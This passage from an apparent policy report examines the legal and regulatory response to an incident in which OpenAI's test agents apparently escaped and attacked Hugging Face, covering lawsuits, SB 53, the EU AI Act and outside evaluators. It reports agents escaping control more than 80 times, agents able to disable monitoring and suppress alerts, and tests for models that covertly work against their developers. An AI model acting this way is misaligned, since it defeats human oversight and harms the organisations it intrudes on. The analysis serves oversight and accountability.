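OpenAI was under considerable pressure by then, however. Hugging Face had made the attack public, and on 4 August a coalition of state attorneys general sent OpenAI a letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General's Office (2026). On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General's Office (2026) announced a subpoena, a legal demand for information, and complained of a "complete lack of oversight". The reports must have been nearly finished by that date, but OpenAI had known for weeks that officials wanted answers. Nobody can say whether it would have invited outsiders in if only its own staff had known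 about the attack.

The reports also covered one incident thoroughly, while the public still knows little about most of the 80 or more others.

### How disclosure became evidence

Bonta announced a formal investigation in September, and at the end of that month his office subpoenaed OpenAI about cybersecurity incidents and risks involving the company and its models (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). He sued on 16 November. Bonta had to start an investigation to ask about these incidents and risks, whereas the European Union's AI Act gives officials the power to request such information.

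The state accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, which under California law means a harm to a community or a considerable number of people. It also accuses the company of breaking the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The title page of the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the statutes behind those two claims but not SB 53. SB 53 could still play a part, because a breach of another law can support a claim of unlawful practice, but the state relies mainly on general laws that apply to any business.

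Those laws reach conduct that SB 53 doesn't. The state doesn't need a death or a catastrophe to argue that OpenAI endangered the public, and it can use any misleading statement about safety, wherever the company made it. Much of its case comes from OpenAI's own words:

| What OpenAI said, according to the state | What it helps the state to argue |
|---|---|
| It tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, in secure environments with robust monitoring | OpenAI misled its customers and the public |
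| AI-powered cyberattacks were a danger, a warning it had given for nearly a decade | The attack was foreseeable |
| It had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing | Hugging Face was not an isolated case |
| Agents used inside the company could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (October 2026) | The danger continues |
| Models become harder to supervise as they become more capable (November 2026) | The danger may grow |

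The first row is the most serious for OpenAI, if California can prove it. The state alleges that in the weeks before the attack, the company ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped and were misusing other people's resources, and that it failed to follow its own internal policies. The remaining statements are candid, and the state would have had less to quote if OpenAI had not warned of cyberattacks or had not published the October finding.

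OpenAI rejects the accusations. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. He pointed to the company's technical report, the independent report it commissioned, its notices to affected organisations and its stronger safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The other companies' incidents support his first point, but they don't refute the charge that OpenAI described its own controls misleadingly.

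The two sides also disagree about whether OpenAI cooperated. The state alleges that the company answered its subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Myrow (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*, reports that Pusateri denied any stonewalling and said OpenAI had briefed Bonta's office several times and had found no other incident as severe as the one at Hugging Face. The state cites the Australian portal in reply. No court had ruled on these allegations when the state filed its suit.

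California wants a court to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation by each of the two named defendants, OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the penalty would be $400,000, which is less than SB 53 allows for a single violation. The penalty would be much larger if the court counted a violation for every customer who read a misleading statement. Otherwise, a court order would probably matter more to OpenAI than the penalties.

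Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor, told Myrow that a judge in the case could order better monitoring, and that discovery, when each side must hand over evidence, could bring out a fuller account of what happened. Myrow adds that this depends on the case not settling before trial.

The Federal Trade Commission is also conducting an industry-wide inquiry, which it confirmed on 30 September, according to Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). Myrow describes the inquiry as following the Hugging Face attack, but Axios reported in *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic over AI safety* (2026) that it began before OpenAI disclosed its part in the attack. Such inquiries can take years. Fifteen other states have demanded that OpenAI preserve its records of the attack.

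### Whether lawsuits teach companies to publish less

A company's lawyers have a reason to cut warnings that could help the other side in court. Suppose a company discovers an incident that outsiders don't know about. Publishing it will do the company 10 units of harm through bad press and legal trouble. Hiding it will do no harm if the incident stays secret and 50 units if it comes out. Publishing does less harm on average when the chance of exposure is above 10/50, or 20 percent.

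If plaintiffs start using such reports against the companies that publish them, and the cost of publishing rises to 20, the company will publish only when the chance of exposure is above 40 percent. It will no longer disclose incidents with a chance between 20 and 40 percent. But if courts also double the cost of being caught concealing an incident, to 100, the threshold returns to 20 percent. The threshold depends on the cost of publishing relative to the cost of being caught. California's suit could raise both, since the state relies on OpenAI's admissions and also attacks it for withholding details.

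The Hugging Face attack was unlikely to be concealed, because the victim knew about it. Concealment is a greater risk when the victim hasn't noticed the intrusion. The Australian government learned of the June intrusion from OpenAI, but a company that expected a lawsuit might have been tempted to say nothing.

OpenAI's behaviour so far doesn't show a strong chilling effect on what it publishes. It reported in early October that agents could disable monitoring, and published its research on supervision a month later, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Both came after Bonta's subpoena, and were awkward findings for a company under investigation to release. If the state's account is right, OpenAI was more guarded in its private answers to Bonta's office than in its public research. Its behaviour since the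 suit would be better evidence, because the suit seeks profits and a court order, which is a bigger threat than a subpoena.

A lawsuit over false reassurance should also have a different effect from one over candid warnings. If California's suit makes companies stop promising constant oversight that they don't provide, readers lose nothing. A private suit filed the same month is more concerning. In Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), four advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, relying heavily on what the companies and their leaders have said about the dangers. They cite Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25 percent chance that AI's future goes very badly, and a Google DeepMind paper on severe harms. An executive who reads that complaint may decide to stop giving estimates.

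The four groups also quote Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale, where the company warns investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. That warning would be hard to withdraw, because securities law requires a company selling shares to disclose its material risks, and omitting this one could expose Anthropic to a different lawsuit.

American aviation protects some safety reports without excusing everything in them. Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and others have been able to report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes the names before sharing the information. The Federal Aviation Administration doesn't use these reports to punish people, and it generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation that the person reported within ten days. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and the agency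 can still act on evidence it gets elsewhere. Operators must separately report accidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, whose findings on the cause cannot be used in a lawsuit for damages.

A similar rule for AI could protect reports of agents that escaped a test environment but did no harm, which may describe many of OpenAI's 80 cases. The attack on Hugging Face would count as an accident, so California could still sue over it. The rule also would not protect misleading statements to customers.

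The aviation scheme would be harder to run for AI developers than for pilots. Removing the name from a report hides one pilot among many thousands, but an anonymous report about a frontier model could come from only a handful of companies. The aviation scheme also mainly protects individuals, who often report problems they didn't create, while an AI developer would want protection from the consequences of its own testing decisions. A scheme that protected engineers who report problems might be closer to the aviation model.

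Confidential reporting can also leave victims unaware that they need to act. This is a smaller problem in aviation, where passengers usually don't have to do anything after a near miss. An organisation whose systems an agent has entered needs to know quickly so that it can change its passwords and find out what the agent took. A confidential report to a public agency would not have helped the Australian government unless the agency or OpenAI also had a duty to tell it.

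## Laws that make safety reports compulsory

In California and the European Union, the largest AI developers must now report certain accidents to an authority, even if no victim has noticed anything. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois has also passed one. The American laws mainly require developers to publish and follow their own safety rules. The EU's AI Act also requires them to assess and reduce the risks, but leaves most of the detail to a voluntary code of practice.

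| Law | Who must comply | What they must publish or report, and how soon | Who checks, and the largest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10²⁶ operations; fuller duties above $500 million in yearly revenue | A safety framework and a report with each new model; critical incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger; summaries of risks from internal use every three months | The Attorney General; $1 million per violation |
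| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Much the same developers | A more detailed framework; incidents within 72 hours | The Attorney General; $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Frontier developers | A safety framework; incident reports | An outside auditor from 2028, then the state |
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations and offered in the EU, unless the AI Office grants a waiver | Evidence that they evaluate their models and reduce large-scale risks; serious incidents within 2 to 15 days under the code | The European Commission's AI Office; €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

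The thresholds are based on the number of calculations used to train a model. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, so the AI Act covers some models that SB 53 does not.

### What each law asks for

Every developer over California's computing threshold must report critical safety incidents, but only those with more than $500 million in revenue must publish a safety framework. Kodama and Chen (2026) note in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a METR guide for the staff of AI companies, that a model deceiving its developer does not count as an incident if it happens in a test designed to provoke deception.

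A large developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. This partly covers the period between when staff start using a model and when its system card comes out. But the summary goes to the state, not the public, and the developer's own framework largely determines what it assesses and when.

Employees outside the safety teams have some protection beyond SB 53. An older section of California's Labor Code protects anyone who reports what they reasonably believe to be a breach of state or federal law. A false statement about catastrophic risk can now violate SB 53, so an engineer on any team can report one to a government agency under the older rule. But if a model seems dangerous and the company has broken no law, the older rule doesn't apply, and only staff who work on risk have SB 53's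 protection.

New York's RAISE Act resembles California's SB 53 in most respects, but it requires more detail in the framework and gives developers 72 hours instead of 15 days to report an incident. New York is also setting up an office in its Department of Financial Services to oversee large developers, whereas California gave the job to existing agencies. SB 315 in Illinois also requires a framework and incident reports, and adds an outside audit.

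A developer can show that it complies with the EU's AI Act by following the code of practice. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have all signed the code's safety chapter. Meta declined, so it has to show compliance by other means, for instance by explaining how its measures differ from those in the code, and it can expect more questions from the AI Office.

The code comes closer than any of the American laws to setting a standard that the firm did not write. California requires a developer to describe how it protects its model weights, while the code requires a signatory to be able to stop at least outside thieves who don't work for a state, disloyal insiders, and a model that tries to copy itself out. The signatory must also have independent evaluators assess a new model, unless the model is about as safe as an earlier one or safer. The code recommends giving evaluators at least twenty business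 days, twice as long as METR had with Claude Opus 5.5. METR's shorter access doesn't prove a breach, because the twenty days are a recommendation and METR did not present its work as a compliance check.

Signatories have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. They must send updates at least every four weeks while the problem continues, and a final report within 60 days of solving it. The reports must include the root cause.

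A shorter deadline would have gained nothing in the case of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July. Counting from that date, a 72-hour limit would have run out on 23 July, the code's five-day limit on 25 July and a 15-day limit on 4 August. OpenAI announced its part in the attack on 21 July, before all three deadlines, and Commission officials said that both OpenAI and Anthropic had told them about their incidents before going public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

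The penalties differ far more than the deadlines. The maximum fine for a company with a turnover of €20 billion would be €600 million in the EU, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

### The firm writes the rules it must obey

The main weakness of the American laws is that they let each company choose the promises it will be held to. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said of SB 53 to Fortune, "It's totally up to them to choose what the rules are." A company that promises more therefore takes on more legal risk than rivals that promise less.

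Suppose a promise to hold every model back for outside testing earns a company goodwill worth 1 unit, and the company sees a 10 percent chance that it will later want to break the promise. Breaking a voluntary promise brings bad press and a loss of 5 units, or 0.5 on average, so the promise is worth making. If the promise is in the document the law requires, breaking it also brings a lawsuit, and the total loss rises to 15 units, or 1.5 on average. The company will therefore make the promise in a voluntary document instead, and the law will not change how it treats its models.

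With the same numbers, a company that sees only a 2 percent chance of breaking a promise faces an average loss of 0.3, which is low enough that it could make the promise binding in the legal document. Readers could then compare the two documents to see which promises the company is nearly sure it will keep.

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. The framework covers cyberattacks, sabotage by AI systems, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate voluntary policy that can go beyond what the law requires.

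Anthropic's general promise to pause, which it dropped in February 2026, was in its voluntary policy. SB 53 requires a company to follow, and to justify changes to, only the framework that the law makes it publish. The law's ban on materially false statements about catastrophic risk also applies to what a company says elsewhere, so Anthropic could not safely lie about that risk in a voluntary Risk Report. But it could stop publishing the report unless it had also promised one in the required framework.

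There are good reasons to keep the legal and voluntary documents separate. The legal one has to use the statute's definitions, and lawyers will read each sentence for what it commits the company to. A company can use a voluntary document to try out ideas that may turn out to be wrong, as Anthropic did in much of its Responsible Scaling Policy. If SB 53 had made every sentence of that policy enforceable, Anthropic might well have written a vaguer one.

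OpenAI's two documents fit the pattern less neatly, because its legal document covers a danger that its voluntary one may leave out. In May 2026 OpenAI published the Frontier Governance Framework that SB 53 requires. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that, under this framework, OpenAI will assess each new model for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, for harmful manipulation and for loss of control. The model gets a "risk tier" from one to three in each category, and each tier requires particular safeguards. The EU's code of practice uses the same four categories. California's list of catastrophic risks doesn't include manipulation, so OpenAI probably wrote the document with both laws in mind.

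### The missing risk tiers

The Midas Project claims that OpenAI has broken SB 53 at least three times in 2026 by not following this document. OpenAI released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. Forlini reports that none of the three system cards mentions the tiers or has a section that matches any of the four categories.

OpenAI replied that it is "confident" it complies with the law. It said its older, voluntary Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its safety work, and the Frontier Governance Framework explains how those practices correspond to particular regulations. OpenAI had published evaluations under the Preparedness Framework for all these models, and had rated Astra "Critical" for cyberattacks.

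This answer is fairly good for cyberattacks, because a reader who knows that Astra reached the highest level of one scale loses little by not seeing its level on another. It is weaker for loss of control, which the Midas Project says the Preparedness Framework does not assess. Outsiders most needed a result in this category, because OpenAI's agents had just escaped from a test and attacked another company.

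OpenAI might say that it promised to assign tiers but never promised to publish them. But SB 53 also requires a large developer to summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it releases a new frontier model. If OpenAI assessed Astra for loss of control under its legal framework, it should have published a summary. If it made no such assessment, it seems to have broken the framework. Its replies to Fortune don't make clear which happened. It would have a better defence if the Preparedness evaluations covered the same risks under different names, and a court would have to compare the documents closely to decide that.

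The Midas Project's reading looks strong to an outsider, but no court had ruled on it. The dispute also shows some value in SB 53. By comparing public documents, Johnston can argue that OpenAI broke the law, which he couldn't say about a voluntary policy. But only the Attorney General can enforce SB 53, so Johnston can't bring the case himself.

### The defence of leaving the method to the firm

Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy who advised the White House in 2025, has defended laws that require developers to state their safety practices but don't prescribe methods. He argues mainly that nobody yet knows the right methods. If a legislature wrote a particular test into law, it would probably choose one that soon became outdated as models improved, and companies would then spend money passing it while better tests went unused.

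Some of the evidence supports him. Models already score too near the top of some of Anthropic's autonomy tests for the results to be very informative. The steamboat law of 1838 prescribed a steering method that Congress had to abandon within five years. A law that requires only a written plan won't go out of date so quickly, and it lets outsiders compare companies' approaches before one becomes compulsory.

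But Ball's argument is against prescribing methods, and a law can set a goal without prescribing a method. The EU code does this for security by specifying which kinds of thieves a developer must be able to stop and letting the developer choose the security measures. A law could also require every developer to assess loss of control and publish the result, whatever test it used. That would avoid much of the argument about OpenAI's missing tiers without writing any particular method into law. Ball's argument is stronger when even the goal is hard to state, as it is for harmful manipulation.

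### What the authorities have done so far

In California, the largest case to date is the Attorney General's November lawsuit against OpenAI, which relies mainly on general laws rather than SB 53. New York's law isn't yet in force. Most of the direct evidence of how authorities use these new powers therefore comes from the EU.

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test models itself, order a developer to fix a problem and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). It has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers. The duties it enforces took effect a year earlier, so developers had already had time to prepare.

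The Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, told Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that this was the first use of the new powers. One set of requests went to the developers of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor a model once it is on sale. A second set, according to a Mondaq briefing, went to more than thirty companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

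Mondaq dates the requests to 29 August, but Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August. The earlier date is probably right, because Mätzler is a lawyer who writes from experience representing AI providers before the Office, and 29 August was a Saturday. Boursorama's *après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reports that Virkkunen posted about the Commission's aims on LinkedIn that weekend. That post may explain the later date.

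The companies probably had to answer, although Mätzler reports that the requests were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq calls them legally binding. Under some EU rules, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives a misleading answer, whereas a formal decision obliges it to reply. Mondaq describes that distinction for certain AI systems, but says that the Commission can fine developers of the underlying models for ignoring a request. Agence Europe also reported that Virkkunen had said earlier in the year that requests "will become mandatory" from August.

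Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* notes that the legal form of the letters to OpenAI and Anthropic was not public. The legal form mattered little in practice because, according to Virkkunen, the companies replied.

The European Commission says it called a special meeting of its Scientific Panel, a group of 60 independent experts, on 9 October to discuss models escaping control. According to press reports cited in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), the experts warned that leading companies were building more powerful models with inadequate security and that many incidents might be going unreported.

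On Friday 6 November the AI Office sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic, this time about particular incidents. It asked how many had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models were responsible. Virkkunen said in Lisbon that the companies had filed incident reports but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*. The Commission had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing.

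That last remark is more worrying, because a bigger fine for late reporting won't reveal an incident the company never noticed. The authority would have to set a standard for how closely developers monitor their agents, or be able to inspect that monitoring.

Companies and regulators can also disagree about which incidents must be reported. A Commission spokesperson confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on the incident at RubyGems, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company. According to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, the Act requires developers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay but doesn't make entirely clear how serious an incident must be. Herbosch (2026), a member of the Commission's Scientific Panel, argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face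 attack, but that future incidents may not have to be reported.

The AI Office is small for this work, which includes checking the answers of companies whose own engineers missed an agent's intrusion for weeks. Earlier in 2026, about 40 of its 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies. Even if all 38 worked on safety, the total would be about 78. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff by 2030 for supervising general-purpose models.

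By early November, the Commission had not announced a breach or a fine. This is unremarkable after three months' work. Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations could follow. Nobody therefore knows yet how the AI Office will act when a company's answers are poor.

### Whether the EU's Act reaches models still in testing

OpenAI and Anthropic could also argue that the Act does not apply to the summer's incidents. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, and the Act exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before the developer puts it on the market or into service. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, quotes this exemption.

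Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the Act "very clearly doesn't apply" to development and testing (*EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026). He said that its drafters had never envisaged agents escaping from a test, and that it would be "a bit of a stretch" to say that a company had put an agent into service when the agent broke out. His reading follows the ordinary sense of putting something into service, which suggests a decision rather than an escape.

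A Commission official took a different view in comments to Euronews, which Bot Mutiny reproduces. The official said the Commission will not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as the official said had happened with Hugging Face. The Commission compares this to a virus escaping from a laboratory. That is a reason for a law to cover escapes, not evidence that this Act does. Hardwareluxx mentions a passage that may help the Commission more, which says the testing exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions. But that passage seems to be about trials that a company plans to run outside the laboratory, and OpenAI had planned to keep its test inside.

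The Commission has a simpler argument for at least one of the models, because the exemption covers only the period before a model reaches the market. Swissinfo's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético* reports that the attack involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a more advanced unreleased model. OpenAI had released its preview of GPT-5.6 in June. If European customers could use that preview, GPT-5.6 Sol was arguably on the market before the attack began in July, so the exemption would not cover a later test of it. OpenAI could answer that it was testing a version without the usual filters, which nobody outside the company could buy.

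Other parts of the law give mixed evidence on whether the Act applies before a model is released. According to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, one recital says that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the Act's duties, but the definition excludes models used for research before release. Commission guidance also says that some duties begin during development, according to Lexis+. For example, a developer must notify the regulator if it expects a model to exceed the computing threshold, and it must document training and testing. These duties would make little sense if the Act did not apply at all before release. However, a duty to keep records of a test does not by itself make the developer liable for what goes wrong during it.

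The Commission may not need to win this argument to get answers. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell models in Europe, and the Commission can ask how they secure and monitor those models. A company that can't contain a model in a test may also be protecting its released models badly, so questions about the escape are relevant to duties that clearly apply. The Commission would need to win the argument only if it tried to fine a company for the escape itself.

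The scope of the exemption also matters for models that companies use but don't sell. Apollo Research interprets the exemption as covering only the time before any deployment, and counts internal use as deployment, so a model would lose the exemption once staff started using it. Apollo accepts that this interpretation is less certain for general-purpose models than for finished systems. If internal use doesn't count as deployment, a developer could run its most capable model internally for a long time without any of these duties.

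If Scannell is right, the Act will not apply to GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI shelved in September, as long as OpenAI only tests it. However, a model that goes beyond its authorised limits is more likely than most to escape from a test.

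## Who checks the reports: standards, access and auditors

A regulator can't act on a false or incomplete safety report unless someone finds the fault. Whoever checks it needs a standard the company did not write, access to what the report describes, and an income that does not depend on pleasing the company. American financial auditors gained these over about seventy years and several scandals. AI safety auditing has barely started, although the White House Accord and a new Illinois law both call for outside auditors.

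### Who writes the standard

The Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), a nonprofit board of specialists, writes the rules for what American public companies can count as profit. The Securities and Exchange Commission oversees the board, and outside auditors check whether each company's accounts follow the rules. As Gallagher points out, nobody thinks a company should write the accounting rules that its auditors apply.

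Illinois's SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". Accountants have such standards. AI has some people who could act as auditors, but no board has written standards for deciding whether an AI model is safe enough. An auditor therefore has to rely on the developer's own framework, and NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) describes the Illinois audits as confirming that companies comply with their own standards.

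Passing such an audit proves little if the framework is weak. For example, an auditor applying xAI's limit on dishonesty would have passed a model that lied in about half of the tests. Gallagher expects Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its legal compliance document, because the company designed the document to be easy to meet.

Even so, an audit against a company's own rules can settle some disputes. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI ever assessed GPT-6 Astra for loss of control under its legal framework. An auditor with the internal records could probably find out in a few days.

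A specialist board could revise a rule without waiting for a legislature, which would partly address the worry of Dean Ball and the American Enterprise Institute that detailed rules can't keep up with AI. But an independent board can give way to industry. In 1993 FASB proposed that companies count the stock options they gave executives as a cost. Companies lobbied hard, the Senate voted 88 to 9 against the idea, and the board settled for letting companies disclose the cost in a footnote. It didn't require them to deduct the cost from profits until 2004, after the Enron scandal. An AI standards board would probably face more pressure, since its rules could delay products as well as lower reported profits.

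Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed another way for experts outside the AI companies to write the rules. The government would set the outcome it wants, such as a maximum rate for some kind of accident. Private regulators, licensed and overseen by the government, would compete to develop technical methods for achieving it. Each AI developer would have to hire one but could choose which. A regulator whose clients missed the target could lose its licence.

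These private regulators could pay engineers well and update their methods quickly. But developers might pick the most lenient one, as steamboat captains did with inspectors after 1838. Only the threat of losing their licence would keep regulators strict enough to prevent this, and the government can't use that threat well unless it can measure the regulators' results. For self-driving cars it can count crashes per mile, but catastrophes are too rare to judge a regulator by how many occur.

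Suppose the government tolerates a 1 percent chance of catastrophe per developer per year, but a lax regulator allows each of its five clients a 5 percent chance. The probability that all five go three years without a catastrophe is 0.95¹⁵, or about 46 percent, so a regulator five times too lenient would still have a perfect record almost half the time. The government would therefore have to judge it by near misses and the quality of its tests, which would require technical expertise of the government's own.

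### What an evaluator needs to see

To check a company's claim that its model can't do something dangerous, an evaluator needs a version of the model without safeguards and time to try several approaches. The evaluator also needs records of how the company trained and used the model, and the freedom to ask staff what happened.

Most outside testers in 2026 get only part of this, as METR did in its ten days with Claude Opus 5.5. Contract terms can also limit what testers publish. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* describes a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

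More time with a model would help only up to a point. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative beyond the test's own setting. Anka Reuel, who studies evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations are getting less accurate as systems grow more complex, particularly where several agents work together. Internal records may be more useful than extra tests because they show what a model did when people used it for real work.

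In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI made the same promise days later. Anthropic's evaluators would have access comparable to an employee's. They could observe training, speak with staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its models, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

The two companies then had to agree on terms. Dario Amodei had said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had promised them "editorial independence". But two people familiar with the talks told Reuters that as late as 5 October both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. They feared that evaluators would take trade secrets to rivals. One measure under discussion was to have employees watch the evaluators work.

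Anthropic told Reuters that this did not accurately describe all its discussions. It said evaluators it had worked with before would control their own methods, conclusions and publications, but that it reserved the right to approve reports from new ones. OpenAI said it wanted to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports. Protecting trade secrets is reasonable, but how a company trains a model may be both its most valuable secret and the best evidence of whether the model is safe.

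On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months to assess whether OpenAI's models could covertly work against their developers. It will test four claims:

- training did not reward such behaviour;
- demanding tests do not bring it out;
- the models have not tried it during internal use;
- OpenAI would be able to detect the reasoning behind it.

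For the initial stage, Apollo gets selected unreleased models, copies saved partway through training, relevant training data, and records of behaviour that the company's monitors flagged. It can also talk to researchers.

Apollo will publish two reports, which will include the questions it could not assess. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how any removal affects its conclusions. The rule on interviews is stricter. If an engineer mentions, for example, that a monitor was off for a week, Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so.

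OpenAI accepted these terms voluntarily, and they are much better than a ten-day test. But thezvi argues in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that they still fall short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised. OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the Accord and did not mention Altman's promise. The arrangement is a pilot, so it may grow into the access he described.

### Resident inspectors at nuclear plants

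American nuclear regulation has had something like embedded evaluators since the late 1970s. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) normally stations at least two resident inspectors at each operating plant. They work there full time, read logs, attend meetings and watch tests. Federal rules entitle them to the same immediate access as regular plant employees and forbid the operator to warn its staff that an inspector is coming. Inspectors usually have to leave a plant after seven years, partly to avoid growing too close to the people there.

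| | METR testing Claude Opus 5.5 | Apollo inside OpenAI | NRC resident inspector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Ten business days | Four months | Full time, usually for up to seven years |
| What the checker sees | The model, on five tasks | Selected models, training data and monitoring records; conversations with researchers | The whole plant and its records |
| Who can change the findings before publication | Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text | OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information | The NRC |
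| Who decides what to do about a bad finding | Anthropic | OpenAI | The NRC, which can order a shutdown |

Resident inspectors can still miss serious problems. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that leaking boric acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the lid of the reactor vessel, leaving only a thin lining to hold in the coolant. The corrosion had gone on for years while NRC inspectors worked at the plant. Even with permanent access, inspectors have to know where to look, which would be harder in AI because the developers themselves don't fully understand how a model will behave.

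### What happened when plants stopped choosing their auditors

The best evidence on auditors' independence comes from a field experiment in Gujarat, India. Large polluting plants there had to hire private auditors, who measured the plants' emissions and reported to the state pollution board. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported a violation risked losing the client.

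*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment, run with the board, that tested an alternative. About half of the 473 plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and sent independent teams to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accurate readings.

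Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulate air pollution. Independent measurements showed that 59 percent did. Under the new system, auditors were 80 percent less likely to pass a plant falsely. Auditors who worked under both systems at once reported more honestly only where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from hiring more honest people.

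The plants with reformed audits also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The worst polluters made the largest cuts. They were most at risk from an honest report because the pollution board could close a plant. Honest audits might have reduced pollution much less if the board could only have published them.

The researchers changed several things at once, so the experiment can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, the common fund, the repeated measurements or the bonus. The repeated measurements would be the hardest to copy in AI, because a second team can measure the same chimney against the same legal limit, but there is no agreed way to measure whether a model is about to become dangerous. A second team could still rerun the tests in a system card. Random assignment would also be less effective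 in AI, because there are only a handful of developers and evaluators and the same ones would soon be paired again.

Anthropic has proposed something similar to the Gujarat reform. Its *Policy on the AI Exponential* says that governments and industry should set standards for evaluators and ensure they have funding and access. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's draft rules would require an evaluator with no financial ties to the developer and use a rating and assignment system to prevent "evaluator shopping".

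Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and is paying for the work. Accenture and Anthropic have also run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Faculty may do excellent work, but a critical report could cost Accenture far more than the fee. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own money.

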